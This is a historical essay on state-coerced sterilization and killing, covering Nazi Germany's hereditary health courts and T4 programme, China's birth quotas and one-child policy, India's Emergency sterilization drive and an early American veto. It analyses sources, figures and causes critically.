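Hitler's cabinet passed the *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases* on 14 July 1933, and it took effect the following January. The text published by German History in Documents and Images lists congenital mental deficiency, schizophrenia, manic depression, hereditary epilepsy, Huntington's disease, hereditary blindness, hereditary deafness and serious hereditary deformity as grounds for sterilization, and also includes chronic alcoholism. Patients could apply for their own sterilization, and a public health doctor or the head of a hospital, nursing home or prison could apply to have them sterilized. Once a court approved the operation, it had to go ahead even if the patient refused, and the authorities could use direct force.

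The legal test for sterilization was a "high probability", according to medical experience, that the patient's children would have serious inherited defects. Huntington's disease meets that test, because each child of a patient has an even chance of inheriting it. But it accounted for less than 1% of cases, according to Ley (2024), in *Eugenic compulsory sterilization in Sachsenhausen concentration camp*. Feeblemindedness accounted for more than half, and doctors and judges diagnosed it partly from a person's social and economic position. The law also listed blindness, although according to Teicher (2019), in *Why Did the Nazis Sterilize the Blind?*, earlier sterilization bills had almost always left it out, and people at the time admitted the supposed threat was marginal.

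Doctors had to report patients they judged to be hereditarily ill. There were 388,400 reports in 1934 and 1935, according to the University of Oregon, which uses the historian Henry Friedlander's figures. Heads of institutions sent 35% of them, public health officers 21% and other doctors 20%. Many doctors in private practice did not report their patients, and Czech and colleagues know of no documented case in which a doctor suffered for it. So a patient's chance of being reported probably depended a good deal on whether she saw a family doctor or lived in an asylum.

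### A court of one judge and two doctors

Each hereditary health court had a judge as chairman, a public health doctor, and another doctor with special knowledge of eugenics. The law, as translated in Eugenical News' *Eugenical Sterilization in Germany* (1933), included some sensible rules. A public health doctor who had applied for a patient's sterilization could not also judge the case. The court could call witnesses, hear experts and order a medical examination, but the public could not attend.

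*Sterilisation on eugenic grounds in the Opole region* reports that the Nazi Party chose the health courts' members or advised on the choice, that only "Aryan" doctors could sit, and that the majority decided. The two doctors on a court could therefore outvote the judge. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that nearly all of Germany's better-known geneticists, psychiatrists and anthropologists sat on these courts at some point. A patient who wanted to challenge eugenic theory might have had to do so in front of the people who had developed it.

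About two-thirds of the reports from 1934 and 1935 reached a court. *The Nazi Doctors* reports that more than 90% of the petitions heard in 1934 led to sterilization and fewer than 5% of appeals succeeded. Ley gives a national average of 85%. The speed of the hearings is better evidence of carelessness than these rates, which could be high because officials had already screened out many of the weaker cases. The court in Erlangen took just under nine minutes on average to decide cases from the local state hospital.

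The British psychiatrist Eliot Slater, who had done research in Munich, described some of the appeals in *Appeals Against Sterilization*. One court spared three "imbecile" young men because they could work on the land. Another spared a musician with manic depression because his talent compensated for the illness. A violent habitual criminal had no proven mental defect, but the court decided that his behaviour justified assuming one. Slater criticized the inconsistency but not the policy. He suspected that the court had the wrong diagnosis for a 25-year-old woman who had done normally at school, but thought the right one would also have justified sterilizing her.

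The judges in these appeals discussed diagnosis, fertility and usefulness, but not whether a state may operate on someone who refuses, because the law already allowed it. Louise Christoph wrote to Hitler that her daughter, whom doctors had diagnosed with schizophrenia, would "rather die than experience such humiliation" but would accept any other way of preventing children. A court could have believed her and still ordered the surgery.

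Some courts did check the evidence. SS doctors at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp applied to sterilize 113 prisoners, and the Berlin court rejected 17 of the 53 applications it decided. It also insisted on hearing prisoners in person, even though the SS ignored its orders for more than a year. Ley describes the members of these courts as devout supporters of the regime and its eugenic goals who objected to how the SS applied the policy. The SS could also defy their rulings. In October 1938, an appeal court ruled that a prisoner named Johannes W. should not be sterilized. The SS kept the ruling from him, took him to a hospital two weeks later and had him sterilized.

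The minutes of these hearings give no sign that anyone was interested in how the prisoners lived. Ley traced 36 men who avoided a sterilization order, and 47% of them were dead within a year.

Czech and colleagues put the total number of sterilizations at 310,000 to 350,000, somewhat below the usual estimate of 400,000. They cite an estimate of about 5,000 deaths, 90% of them women. Since surgeons sterilized similar numbers of men and women, roughly one in 35 to 40 of the sterilized women died. When the regime wanted to sterilize people whom the law did not cover, it bypassed the courts. From 1937, doctors sterilized 600 to 800 children of white German mothers and non-white soldiers from the French colonies, although the children had none of the diseases listed in the law.

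### How much came from America?

American eugenicists quickly claimed some credit for the German sterilization law. In 1933 the Eugenics Record Office's journal, Eugenical News, wrote that "doubtless" the laws of 27 American states had given Germany the experience it used. American Heritage's *American Eugenics, an Inspiration to Hitler* (2024) quotes the journal as saying that the German statute "reads almost like" Laughlin's American model law. Marie Kopp, an American observer, reported that the German courts operated "in entire fairness". In 1936 the University of Heidelberg gave Laughlin an honorary degree. The Rockefeller Foundation had helped to establish the Berlin institute whose scientists later examined the children of the colonial soldiers.

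All this is good evidence of mutual admiration and some shared funding, but weaker evidence that Americans caused the law, because Germans had their own proposals. *Sterilized by the State* (2013) describes a proposal that included compulsion, which a man named Boeters sent to the government of Saxony in 1923. The Nazi law built on a 1932 German draft that would have allowed voluntary sterilization. Even Popenoe's admiring American article of 1934, *The German Sterilization Law*, called the law "no hasty improvisation" and traced it to years of discussion among eugenicists.

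Historians still disagree about Laughlin's part in Germany's 1933 sterilization law. Czech and colleagues say that the Germans based it partly on his model, while *The Germans are beating us at our own game*, a study of contacts between the two movements, finds direct American influence difficult to establish. The German drafters knew the American laws well. The American example probably made compulsory sterilization look more respectable, but Germany might well have adopted some kind of sterilization law without it. Museum of Tolerance's *Coercive Sterilization in Nazi Germany* leaves open whether a democratic parliament would have passed the law, and says only that the Center Party would certainly have voted against it. None of this evidence connects American eugenicists with the killing of German patients.

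### The killing programme

The lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche argued in 1920 for legalizing the "annihilation of life unworthy of living", with experts deciding whose lives qualified. German doctors and lawyers were divided over the idea, and the Nazi regime never legalized it.

The killing inside Germany started with children. On 18 August 1939, a ministry told doctors and midwives to fill in a questionnaire about every disabled child aged three or under. Three medical experts used the questionnaires to choose which children to send to special hospital wards, where doctors and nurses killed them, usually with overdoses of sedatives. The staff lied to the parents about what the wards were for.

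The programme for adults was later called T4, after its headquarters at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin. Hitler's secret letter allowed selected doctors to grant a "mercy death" to patients they considered terminally ill, though most of those killed were long-term psychiatric patients. The directors of psychiatric institutions filled in a form about each patient. About 40 consultant doctors judged from the forms who should die, without examining the patients, and T4's medical director made the final decision. Staff then took those selected to one of six killing centres and gassed them with carbon monoxide.

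Wilhelm Werner entered a Bavarian asylum as a young man with a diagnosis of "idiocy", and doctors sterilized him sometime between 1934 and 1938. He made more than 40 drawings about what he called the "triumph of sterelation". T4 staff killed him at Pirna-Sonnenstein in 1940. He was already unable to have children, so killing him did nothing to advance the eugenic objective.

American soldiers found T4's statistics in a locked filing cabinet at Hartheim, one of the killing centres. The ledger in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Hartheim Register* lists month by month how many people the centres "disinfected", meaning killed. It counts 35,224 people in 1940 and 70,273 in all by August 1941. According to JewishGen, a Jewish family-history organization, the statistics came with an estimate that the state would save 885,439,800 Reichsmarks on food, clothing and accommodation over ten years.

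That number looks precise because it is exactly 70,273 people multiplied by a flat 12,600 marks each. The flat amount matches a cost of 3.50 marks a day for ten years of 360 days, and the calculation assumes that every patient would otherwise have lived for another ten years. Shared among roughly 80 million Germans, the savings come to about 1.10 marks per person per year. T4's officials had applied the eugenicists' reasoning about small shared gains in their accounts, without counting the patients' loss.

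### Protest, and what it stopped

The programme was supposed to be secret, but families and neighbours soon noticed the deaths. Relatives and churchmen protested, and people in Vienna demonstrated against the transports. Lothar Kreyssig, a judge in Brandenburg responsible for patients under guardianship, complained to the justice minister in 1940 and accused the head of Hitler's Chancellery of murder. The minister showed him Hitler's letter. Kreyssig refused to accept that it made the killings legal, and had to give up his post as a judge.

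On 3 August 1941, Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings in a sermon, and copies spread widely. Three weeks later Hitler suspended the transports to the gas chambers. Czech and colleagues think the sermon contributed to his decision, since he needed public support for an increasingly difficult war against the Soviet Union. But by then T4 had also reached its planners' original target of about 70,000 deaths. Von Galen did not defend the Jews, and in the same sermon he blamed them for their own misfortunes.

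The halt applied only to the gassing of asylum patients. *Euthanasia tactics* notes that the order exempted the children's programme, and staff in ordinary hospitals went on killing adults with starvation, cold and drugs. These are the estimates that Czech and colleagues give for each part of the killing:

| Victims and method | Years | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum patients gassed under T4 | 1940 to 1941 | about 70,000 |
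| Disabled children on special wards | 1939 to 1945 | 7,000 to 10,000 |
| Patients starved, neglected or overdosed in hospitals | 1939 to 1945, mostly after August 1941 | up to 120,000 |
| Patients in Poland and the Soviet Union, shot, gassed or blown up | 1939 to 1945 | about 40,000 |
| Sick concentration camp prisoners gassed at T4 centres | 1941 to 1943 | up to 10,000 |

The protest therefore ended the most visible method, the transports that whole towns could see, but most of the hospital deaths came afterwards. T4 staff also took their experience to the camps where the SS murdered the Jews of occupied Poland. Irmfried Eberl, a doctor who had directed two of the killing centres, became commander of Treblinka. According to the Disability Social History Project's *Nazis, Eugenics, and the T-4 Program* (2021), staff at Kaufbeuren killed a four-year-old boy on 29 May 1945, three weeks after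 the war in Germany ended.

### Science, ideology, war or money?

T4's assessors paid more attention to whether a patient could work than to heredity. In March 1941 two of the programme's leaders agreed to kill everyone who could not do productive work even inside an asylum. Some historians argue that the killers mainly wanted to remove disabled people from the national gene pool, and JewishGen quotes one who wrote that "heredity determined the selection of the victims". The records of who lived and who died fit that argument poorly. Most of the people T4 killed were long-term asylum residents, who were unlikely to have children anyway.

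According to Weindling, Hitler was already claiming in 1929 that spending on disabled and mentally ill people threatened German health. Mother Jones' *The Forgotten History of Disabled Children Under Nazism* describes sums that schoolchildren later did about this spending, including one that put the cost of a mentally ill person at 4 marks a day. But cost cannot explain the treatment of Jewish patients. From the summer of 1940, T4 targeted all of them, including those who could work, and killed about 2,500.

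The war affected the timing of the killings. Officials backdated Hitler's letter to 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, and argued that the killings would free resources for the military. The war also made secrecy easier. But planning had begun before the invasion, since the ministry had sent out the children's questionnaire two weeks earlier.

Many leading psychiatrists also had a professional motive, since they hoped to raise the standing of their field by concentrating on patients they could cure. JewishGen quotes Paul Nitsche, T4's second medical director, as saying "Now we can perform some real therapy" about clearing the asylums.

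Eugenics had made it a habit to rank people by their value to the nation, with doctors as the judges. Nazi ideology removed the constraint against killing those ranked lowest. By 1941 the usual test for killing a patient was whether he or she could work, which an assessor could judge correctly. Better knowledge of genetics would have shown that many of the sterilization courts' diagnoses were worthless, but it would not have saved a patient who really was too ill to work.

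### What dividing the work did

The director who filled in a patient's form did not decide whether the patient died, the consultant who marked the form never met the patient, and the doctor at the killing centre received people whom others had already selected. Each could describe his own role as small or technical, which probably made it easier to take part. But not everyone seems to have felt like a minor functionary. Lifton describes Friedrich Mennecke, a T4 assessor, as proud that the regime honoured him and classed him as "essential".

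*Six Values Never to Silence* argues that professional training had also redirected doctors' sense of duty from their patients to the state's goals for society. From 1939, German medical students took a compulsory course in medical ethics that taught them to put the flourishing of the German people before everything else. A doctor who believed this could take part in the killing without deceiving himself about what he was doing.

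The hospital killings after August 1941 are the strongest evidence that the division of work explains only part of what happened. Doctors and nurses chose patients in their own wards and starved or drugged them, and they killed more people than T4 had. Nobody forced psychiatrists to take part, and some refused without apparent penalty. Elisabeth Hecker, who ran a clinic for young people in Silesia, sent children to the local killing unit and sought permission to have them killed even when their parents insisted on taking them home. She kept working after the war, and colleagues praised her as the founder of juvenile psychiatry in Germany. In 1979 she received the Cross of Merit, First Class.

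## What happened when China and India set targets for births?

Chinese medical teams performed 20.7 million sterilizations in 1983, about fifty times the usual estimate for the whole Nazi period. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) gives this figure and calls 1983 "a particularly dreadful year". The officials behind the campaign wanted fewer births, and it hardly mattered whose, so they did not need to believe that the people sterilized had bad genes. India's government had pursued the same aim during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when it gave each state a sterilization target.

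Ideas about the quality of a population persisted. *China's Population Policy In Historical Context* (White, 2016) describes how worry about population growth had become mixed with fear of growing nonwhite populations. In China, parents whose first child had a serious disability were allowed to have another. But China's limits were looser for ethnic minorities than for the Han majority, the opposite of what a racial eugenicist would have wanted. They were also stricter for educated couples in the cities than for poor farmers in remote areas.

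### Birth quotas under Mao

In February 1957, Mao Zedong complained that factories had plans for making cloth, tables and steel, but "there is no plan for producing humans". He suggested a ministry of birth control. He changed his mind more than once about how urgent this was, but in 1971 China's State Council set targets to cut annual population growth from 2.5% to 1% in the cities and 1.5% in the countryside by 1975.

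The campaign's slogan was "later, longer, fewer". Women had to wait until 25 to marry in the cities and 23 in the countryside. Couples had to leave at least four years between births, and could have two children in the city or three in the countryside. Birth planning workers kept records of women's contraceptives and menstrual cycles to catch unauthorized pregnancies early. Some factories had quotas for births as well as for production, and a woman without an allotment was not supposed to get pregnant even if she was below the two-child limit. Officials warned families that a child born over the quota would get no ration coupons or schooling.

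Whyte, Wang and Cai use the health ministry's counts of operations as evidence that the coercion started well before the one-child policy of 1980. (The 1979 figure for intrauterine devices, or IUDs, is from a shorter article by Whyte.)

| Year | Abortions | Sterilizations | IUD insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 3.9 million | 1.7 million | 6.2 million |
| 1973 | 5.1 million | 3.0 million | 14.0 million |
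| 1979 | 7.9 million | 5.3 million | roughly double 1971 |
| 1983 | 14.4 million | 20.7 million | 17.8 million |

Over the 1970s, China's total fertility rate (the number of children an average woman would have at current birth rates) fell from almost six to 2.7 or 2.8. Whyte, Wang and Cai have no doubt that coercion was the main reason. Someone who cared only about the number of births could therefore call the campaign a success. But Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018) point out in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* that fertility in Thailand followed a similar path without coercion, which makes it harder to say how much of China's decline required force.

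### A Dutch equation

In the spring of 1975, a Chinese delegation arrived unannounced at Twente University of Technology in the Netherlands. The professor who would have received them was away, so a young mathematician, Geert Jan Olsder, looked after one of the visitors, a missile scientist named Song Jian. Waning's *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT* tells the story from Olsder's memories. The two men ran out of things to talk about and went to the campus bar, where Olsder brought up his group's population research. The group was studying how to correct the wrong mix of ages on an imaginary island with no migration. Song was immediately interested. They met again in 1978 at a congress on automatic control in Helsinki.

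Olsder's field, control theory, is the mathematics of steering a system towards a chosen state, for example by adjusting a missile's course. In Olsder and Strijbos, in *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, the system is a country's population, and the births are what the planner adjusts. Let p(t, r) be the number of people of age r at time t, let μ(r) be the death rate at that age, and let u(t) be the number of births per unit of time. Then

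∂p/∂t + ∂p/∂r = −μ(r) · p(t, r)

p(t, 0) = u(t)

The first line means that everyone ages at the same speed and that some people at each age die. If a country has 10 million 30-year-olds and 0.2% of them die during the year, it will have 9.98 million 31-year-olds next year. The second line means that the planner sets the number of newborns. Together with the number of people of each age at the start, the two lines determine the whole future population. Adding up p(t, r) over all ages gives its total size.

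Olsder and Strijbos asked how to move from a large population to a smaller one as quickly as possible. With no other conditions, the answer is simply to cut births to the final level at once and wait one lifetime. But for a while that would leave very few workers for each old person, so they required that people of working age always make up at least a given share of the population.

They admitted that their first example was not very realistic, but it shows the method well. Nobody dies before the maximum age, say 80. Everyone in the younger half of the age range counts as a worker, and workers must be at least a third of the population. One of the best plans is to halve births immediately, again after 40 years, and again after 80. Births then stay constant for a whole lifetime, so after 160 years the population is an eighth of its original size and has a stable mix of ages. No plan that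 ends with a stable mix can shrink the population further in that time without breaking the rule about workers.

The only protection in this model is the constraint about workers, which protects the economy. The equations do not include the loss to a couple who want a second child and do not have one, or describe how the planner gets people to have exactly u(t) babies. Near the end, Olsder and Strijbos mention a minimum level of fertility as a constraint they had not considered. They also acknowledge the larger omission, writing that their paper was "not concerned with the social and political problems involved" in managing a population. That is reasonable for a piece of mathematics, but a government that used the result would have to deal with those problems outside the model.

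### Was it the Club of Rome?

In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group concerned about the world's future, issued *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model to argue that the world would reach its limits within a century if consumption and population kept growing as they were. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), Greenhalgh traces the policy's core ideas to Western science and disputes the common American picture of it as simply the work of a repressive communist regime. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she adds that Song "boldly and arbitrarily" modified the Club of Rome's work for China.

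The Seneca Effect's *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* (2022), a blog post sympathetic to the Club, calls this a legend. It reports that the proceedings of the Helsinki congress contain 294 papers, none of them on population growth, and list no Club members as participants. It also points out that a chart Song published in 1981 only extends population trends, whereas *The Limits to Growth* modelled resources and pollution too. The post also expresses doubt that Song went to Helsinki.

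Olsder remembers meeting Song there, which answers the last doubt. The Club's work had inspired the Dutch research that Song heard about in 1975, so the Club could have influenced him that way even though the blog is probably right that the congress was not a gathering of population alarmists. Song seems to have taken his alarm about population from the general mood of the 1970s and his mathematics from control theory.

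### Four billion people

UC Irvine School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes Song as a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser. Under Mao, the government had practically destroyed sociology and demography, while most defence scientists could carry on working. When China's leaders wanted scientific advice about population in the late 1970s, they had few demographers to ask, but they could turn to Song, a confident missile scientist with a computer.

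China Daily's *Song Jian* (2011), an admiring profile in a state newspaper, says that Song found in 1977 that China's population had grown by an average of 2.5% a year for ten years. He concluded that it could reach four billion by 2050. The ten-year average was a poor guide to the future, because growth had already slowed to 1.57% by 1975. A population doubles in 28 years at 2.5% annual growth, but takes 44 years at 1.57%.

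Song's group later projected 4.3 billion people by 2080. Wang and colleagues trace this number to an assumption that Chinese women would keep having three children each for a hundred years. A rough calculation gives almost the same result. A population replaces itself when women have about 2.1 children each, so with three children, each generation is 3/2.1 = 1.43 times as large as the one before. Over four generations of 25 years, a population of one billion grows to 1.43⁴, or about 4.2 billion. At 2.7 children, close to the real figure by 1979, the same calculation gives 2.7 billion, so 0.3 fewer children per woman lowers the forecast by about 1.4 billion. Fertility had also just halved in ten years, so there was little reason to think it would stay the same for the next hundred.

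Song's group also claimed that China's best population in about 2080 would be 700 million or less. The 1982 census counted 1.008 billion. Equations for ageing and death can't show that 700 million people is better than a billion, so the group was choosing an objective, but it presented that choice as a scientific finding. Once the leaders accepted the number, the case for low fertility followed fairly easily, because a country can only shrink that much in a century if most couples have fewer than two children. Song's group concluded that fertility had to be closer to one child per woman.

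### What the rivals proposed

Liang Zhongtang, a self-taught demographer who never went to college, opposed the one-child limit from the start. He told Marketplace (2010), an American radio programme, that he had warned in the late 1970s about ageing, a shortage of workers and soldiers, and families in which one child would have to support two parents and four grandparents. He also thought it unrealistic to expect every farmer to stop at one child.

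Liang met Song at a conference in Chengdu in 1979. Song could use a computer to calculate a hundred years of population figures in an hour, and the head of the State Council's family planning office was captivated. "At that time, who had computers?" Liang recalled. Liang guessed then that the leaders would accept Song's methods. But a faster computer did not improve the data or the assumption about fertility. Officials trusted Song's advice about villages because he had succeeded with missiles, much as people may trust an AI system in one field because it did well in another.

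In a separate profile of Greenhalgh, Marketplace (2010) reports that China's leaders discussed voluntary and two-child alternatives and acknowledged that a one-child policy might leave too few workers, soldiers and people to care for the old. They treated these risks as secondary to economic growth. It is therefore hard to blame the decision on bad forecasting alone, since they foresaw the side effects fairly accurately.

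In September 1980, China's leaders defended the decision in an open letter to Communist Party members, which all the newspapers published. Their one good argument was that even when women have fewer children each, the population keeps growing for decades if a very large generation is just reaching the age to have them. They warned that there would be 1.5 billion people by the end of the century if nothing changed. The official target was to stay under 1.2 billion.

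A two-child limit might have been enough to meet that target. Whyte (2015), in *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy*, cites a study Greenhalgh co-wrote soon after the policy's launch, which found that two children per couple and a minimum marriage age of 25 could have kept the population under 1.2 billion in 2000. That calculation also assumed that people would obey, so it does not prove that a milder policy would have met the target, but it shows that someone could accept the target without accepting the one-child limit.

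### Did the scientists decide?

Greenhalgh says in *Just One Child* that a few aerospace engineers "hijacked" population policymaking and produced a strategy that treated people like missiles. In her 2005 article, she says that Song redefined the problem, created the one-child solution and persuaded the leaders that it was the only way out. She grants that the turn to science did some good by breaking a political deadlock over population. White also says that scientists persuaded Deng Xiaoping, by then China's leader, that the policy was necessary.

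Whyte, Wang and Cai think the policy came mainly from politics. Deng and his colleagues were desperate for faster growth in income per person, and were already considering a one-child policy in 1978. Song's projections, starting in 1979, then gave them a "purportedly scientific rationale". The three scholars still cite Greenhalgh's book for much of their account, and agree with her that Song's science was bad. They disagree with her mainly about whether the scientists led the politicians to the policy or justified one the politicians already wanted.

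White's earlier book offers a third explanation, which Jacka (2007) summarizes in *Population Governance in the PRC*, a review of three books on the subject. In White's view, the policy grew from Mao's idea that the state should plan births as it plans production, and once officials had accepted quotas for babies, a quota of one was a radical but logical next step. Jacka objects that this reduces a messy history to the development of a single idea and makes it harder to see what particular people and institutions did.

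The dates support Whyte, Wang and Cai on two points. China was coercing women by the early 1970s, before Song had heard of Olsder's equation, and its leaders were discussing a one-child limit before the Chengdu conference. But the leaders had not settled on that limit in 1978, since they were still discussing alternatives afterwards. Song probably mattered most at that stage, by making Liang's two-child proposal look soft and unscientific. Whyte, Wang and Cai admit that the record of the decision is still unclear, and no minutes of the key meetings are public. Olsder, who has an obvious reason to hope he was not responsible, believes that the policy would have come without him, perhaps in a slightly different form.

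If the leaders had mostly made up their minds, they were using Song's standing as an expert to get other people to defer, not really deferring to him themselves. A provincial official who doubted the policy now had to dispute a computer projection as well as oppose the Politburo.

### How the quotas worked

In China, a couple needed an official permit to have a child. Women of childbearing age had regular gynaecological examinations, and officials pressed any woman with an unplanned pregnancy to have an abortion immediately. In the cities, employers controlled housing, health care and jobs, so most people complied. Urban fertility had already fallen to about 1.5 births per woman by 1978. Officials struggled mainly in the countryside, where parents relied on a son to support them in old age.

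Village officials also had quotas, and missing one could end their careers. White describes how officials made women attend endless meetings, took them away on trucks for abortions, destroyed families' houses and detained grandparents until a pregnant woman gave in. Liang remembered a woman who looked at him from the abortion table, as if to ask why this was happening.

During China's 1983 sterilization drive, officials also forced the operation on women who had finished having children and were using contraception reliably. Sterilizing these women prevented almost no births, but it counted toward the local quota, which was for operations. One of the enforcement methods the government prohibited in 1995 was meeting population targets by refusing births that the local plan allowed. Some officials had evidently been doing this to leave a margin of safety.

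The quotas also damaged the information planners needed to correct their policies, because the officials who counted births could be punished for the numbers they reported. It was often easier for a village official to report a false number than to fight with neighbours and relatives. From the early 1990s, an official who met every economic target could still lose a promotion over births, which gave officials more reason to lie. By 1995 a survey put fertility at 1.4 births per woman, and many Chinese demographers did not believe it.

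Villagers resisted by leaving home until the baby was born, paying bribes for permits and sometimes attacking officials. Some killed newborn daughters, and from the mid-1980s more of them used sex-selective abortion. Jacka questions whether scholars should call infanticide "resistance", since these parents were under pressure and desperate. Olsder's equation does not distinguish boys from girls. In 1984 the government gave in to the preference for sons and let most rural couples whose first child was a girl have a second child.

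### Four hundred million births

China's fertility rebounded after an initial drop in 1980 and was higher in 1990 than when the one-child policy began. One reason was that the government had inadvertently encouraged earlier marriage. A new marriage law in 1980 made it easier to marry in one's early twenties, and officials focused on the number of children neglected the older rule about marrying late. The average age at marriage fell by about two years. Fertility dropped below replacement level around the start of the 1990s, when incomes and education were rising quickly, and China's East Asian neighbours reached similar levels without compulsion. About 70% of the total decline since 1970 happened before the one-child policy started.

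China's family planning commission nevertheless claimed that its work had prevented 400 million births. The claim is based on a study that extended the straight-line trend in birth rates from 1950 to 1970 as far as 1998, when it predicted 28.4 births per 1,000 people. Whyte, Wang and Cai found that in 16 countries with birth rates similar to China's in 1970 but no compulsory programme, the average had fallen to 22.0 by 1998. In a population of 1.25 billion, the difference is about eight million births a year. The original study estimated that 338 million births had been prevented since 1970. Officials later raised the figure to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, which attributed all the prevented births to the one-child policy.

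The demographer Daniel Goodkind defended a number of this size in 2017. According to Science's *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* (2017), he estimated that China's policies since 1970 had kept the population from growing by another 360 to 520 million people, and that the total could approach a billion by 2060. Wang and colleagues replied that his own method gives 257 million births prevented by 2005 if China is compared with Vietnam, and 381 million if it is compared with the 16 countries. The estimate evidently depends heavily on which comparison is used to represent China without birth limits. Goodkind's claim that the campaigns of the 1970s had a large effect is better supported, since his critics agree with it. But those campaigns came before the one-child policy, so their effect does not strengthen the case for it.

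In 1984 Liang persuaded the leadership to test his alternative in Yicheng, a county in northern China, by allowing couples two children if they married late and waited between births. By the 2000 census, he says, the county's birth rate was below the national average. Yicheng's fertility had already fallen steeply in the 1970s, so this was not a clean experiment, and a single county may not be typical. Still, the surge in births that supporters of the stricter limit feared did not happen there.

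China ended the one-child limit in 2015 and allowed three children in 2021. It now has the ageing population that Liang predicted, a shortage of workers and millions of men who cannot find wives. Olsder calls himself neutral on the one-child policy. He acknowledges distressing individual cases but thinks that "on a macro level" one can defend it if the aim is to shrink a population. That is true only in the sense that almost any method of preventing births serves that aim.

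### Ehrlich, the donors and India

The American biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that overpopulation would soon cause mass death. Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, an essay comparing eugenics with population control, quotes his proposal to sterilize all Indian men with three or more children. He wanted the United States to send helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors. He defended the plan as "coercion in a good cause" and compared population growth to a cancer that only radical surgery could cure.

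Ehrlich restated his argument in 2015, when he compared having as many babies as one wants to throwing garbage into a neighbour's yard. Children do use resources that other people need, and governments do restrict behaviour that harms others, but cities respond to dumping by fining people or removing the garbage, not by operating on them. Ehrlich justified going further by claiming an emergency, as Laughlin had with his "social menace". The hundreds of millions of deaths that Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s did not occur.

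Donors had more direct influence on India than Ehrlich did. According to Astral Codex Ten, President Lyndon Johnson made American aid conditional on sterilizations, and the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations funded much of India's programme. When India asked the World Bank for help in 1975, the bank, under Robert McNamara, made its support conditional on more sterilizations. American influence extended well beyond India. *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World* (2021) attributes much of the growth of population control and academic demography after the Second World War to American philanthropies.

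The essay overstates Ehrlich's influence in saying that his ideas led to several million forced sterilizations. Johnson left office in January 1969, months after Ehrlich's book came out, so the book can explain little of his policy. Indian states had also considered compulsion before the Emergency. Foreign money and approval made a sterilization drive more attractive to the Indian government, but they do not explain why police rounded up men at railway stations.

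### Certificates and medals

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared the Emergency in June 1975, after a court found her guilty of electoral malpractice. The Emergency let her jail opponents and censor newspapers. A constitutional amendment in 1976 gave the central government power over family planning, which had been the states' responsibility. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, gave every state's chief minister a sterilization quota to meet by any means possible.

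The pressure then passed down through the administration. Chief ministers competed to impress Sanjay Gandhi, and commissioners who did well received gold medals. Ordinary government employees could be denied promotions and pay until they had the operation or recruited their assigned number of other people. Citizens needed a sterilization certificate to renew a rickshaw or scooter licence, and hospitals suspended free treatment for people who could not show one. Some officials detained students whose parents had not had the operation. Police also picked up poor people at bus stops and railway stations, regardless of age or marital status.

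About eight million people had the operation over two years. Astral Codex Ten guesses that well under half of them were willing by any standard its readers would accept. No survey supports that guess. The paperwork would be hard to use for a better estimate, because a man who needed the certificate to get his salary would usually have signed a consent form.

Suppose a schoolteacher must recruit ten people for sterilization and will not be paid until all ten have had the surgery. Four volunteer because they already have large families and want no more children. An honest talk about the risks might put off two of them, so the teacher has a reason to keep it short. An elderly widower who needs hospital treatment is easier to recruit than a healthy young father with a job, although sterilizing the widower will probably prevent no births. The teacher's report will list ten operations either way,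 without distinguishing the willing patients from the others, and the official who reads it has no reason to ask because he has a quota too.

A target does not have to work this way. Health services set vaccination targets without arresting people to meet them, and many Indians did want contraception. A target for how many villages have a clinic, or for how many people hear about their options, gives staff a reason to offer something. A target endangers patients when it counts completed operations and staff lose salary for each refusal. Patients may still have the right to refuse on paper, but the staff who are supposed to respect it cannot afford to. Officials in Utah had similar power over patients who could leave the institution only if they were sterilized.

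### The election of 1977

In January 1977 Indira Gandhi unexpectedly called a general election. Her Congress party lost in March, for the first time since independence, and she and Sanjay lost in their own constituencies. Congress won no seats in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, the two states that had gone furthest beyond their sterilization quotas. The new government dropped compulsion, and the number of operations fell steeply.

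Voters were also angry about the arrests and the censorship, so sterilization alone does not explain the result. The election could stop the campaign without settling any question about demography. A farmer with no opinion on India's ideal population could still vote against the people who had sent the police to his village. India's campaign threatened millions of men with votes and relatives. Virginia's law applied to a small group of people in institutions, and Carrie Buck had no comparable power there.

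The Washington Post reported that India's sterilization campaign had probably set back efforts to limit the country's population by a generation, and it gave this more attention than it gave the people whom officials had forced into surgery. It also quoted a West European economist who called compulsory sterilization "an obscenity" but saw no way to cope with India's population without compulsory birth control. But India's birth rate kept falling in the following decades under mostly voluntary programmes.

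India's Emergency lasted 21 months, while China's one-child limit lasted 35 years. According to Greenhalgh, China's leaders realized within years that the policy had been a "terrible mistake" because of the brutality and the damage to families, but felt unable to admit it to the public.

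## Why did some governments refuse coercion while others adopted it?

Pennsylvania's legislature passed a compulsory sterilization bill in March 1905, two years before Indiana enacted the first such law in the United States, but the governor vetoed it nine days later. He was a lawyer and, like most of the politicians who refused coercion in the following decades, had no special knowledge of heredity. These politicians heard from much the same kinds of experts as the politicians who accepted it.

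### Two American governors

The Pennsylvania bill was titled "An act for the prevention of idiocy". Eugenics Archive's *Pennsylvania passes legislation permitting eugenic sterilization* describes how it would have worked. Each institution would employ a surgeon, who would examine the inmates with its chief physician. If these experts and the trustees agreed that an inmate should not have children, and a year in the institution had brought no improvement, the surgeon could perform whatever operation they considered "safest and most effective".

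Governor Samuel Pennypacker took that phrase literally. He replied that the safest and most effective method would be to cut off the inmates' heads, in a passage quoted in *In the name of eugenics* (Kevles, 1995). His more serious objection was that the operation would "inflict cruelty upon a helpless class" that the state had undertaken to protect. He also doubted the science, arguing that idiocy had many causes nobody understood. His objection to the cruelty didn't depend on his being right about the science, because a state that has taken people in to protect them breaks that promise by injuring them, whatever their children would have been like.

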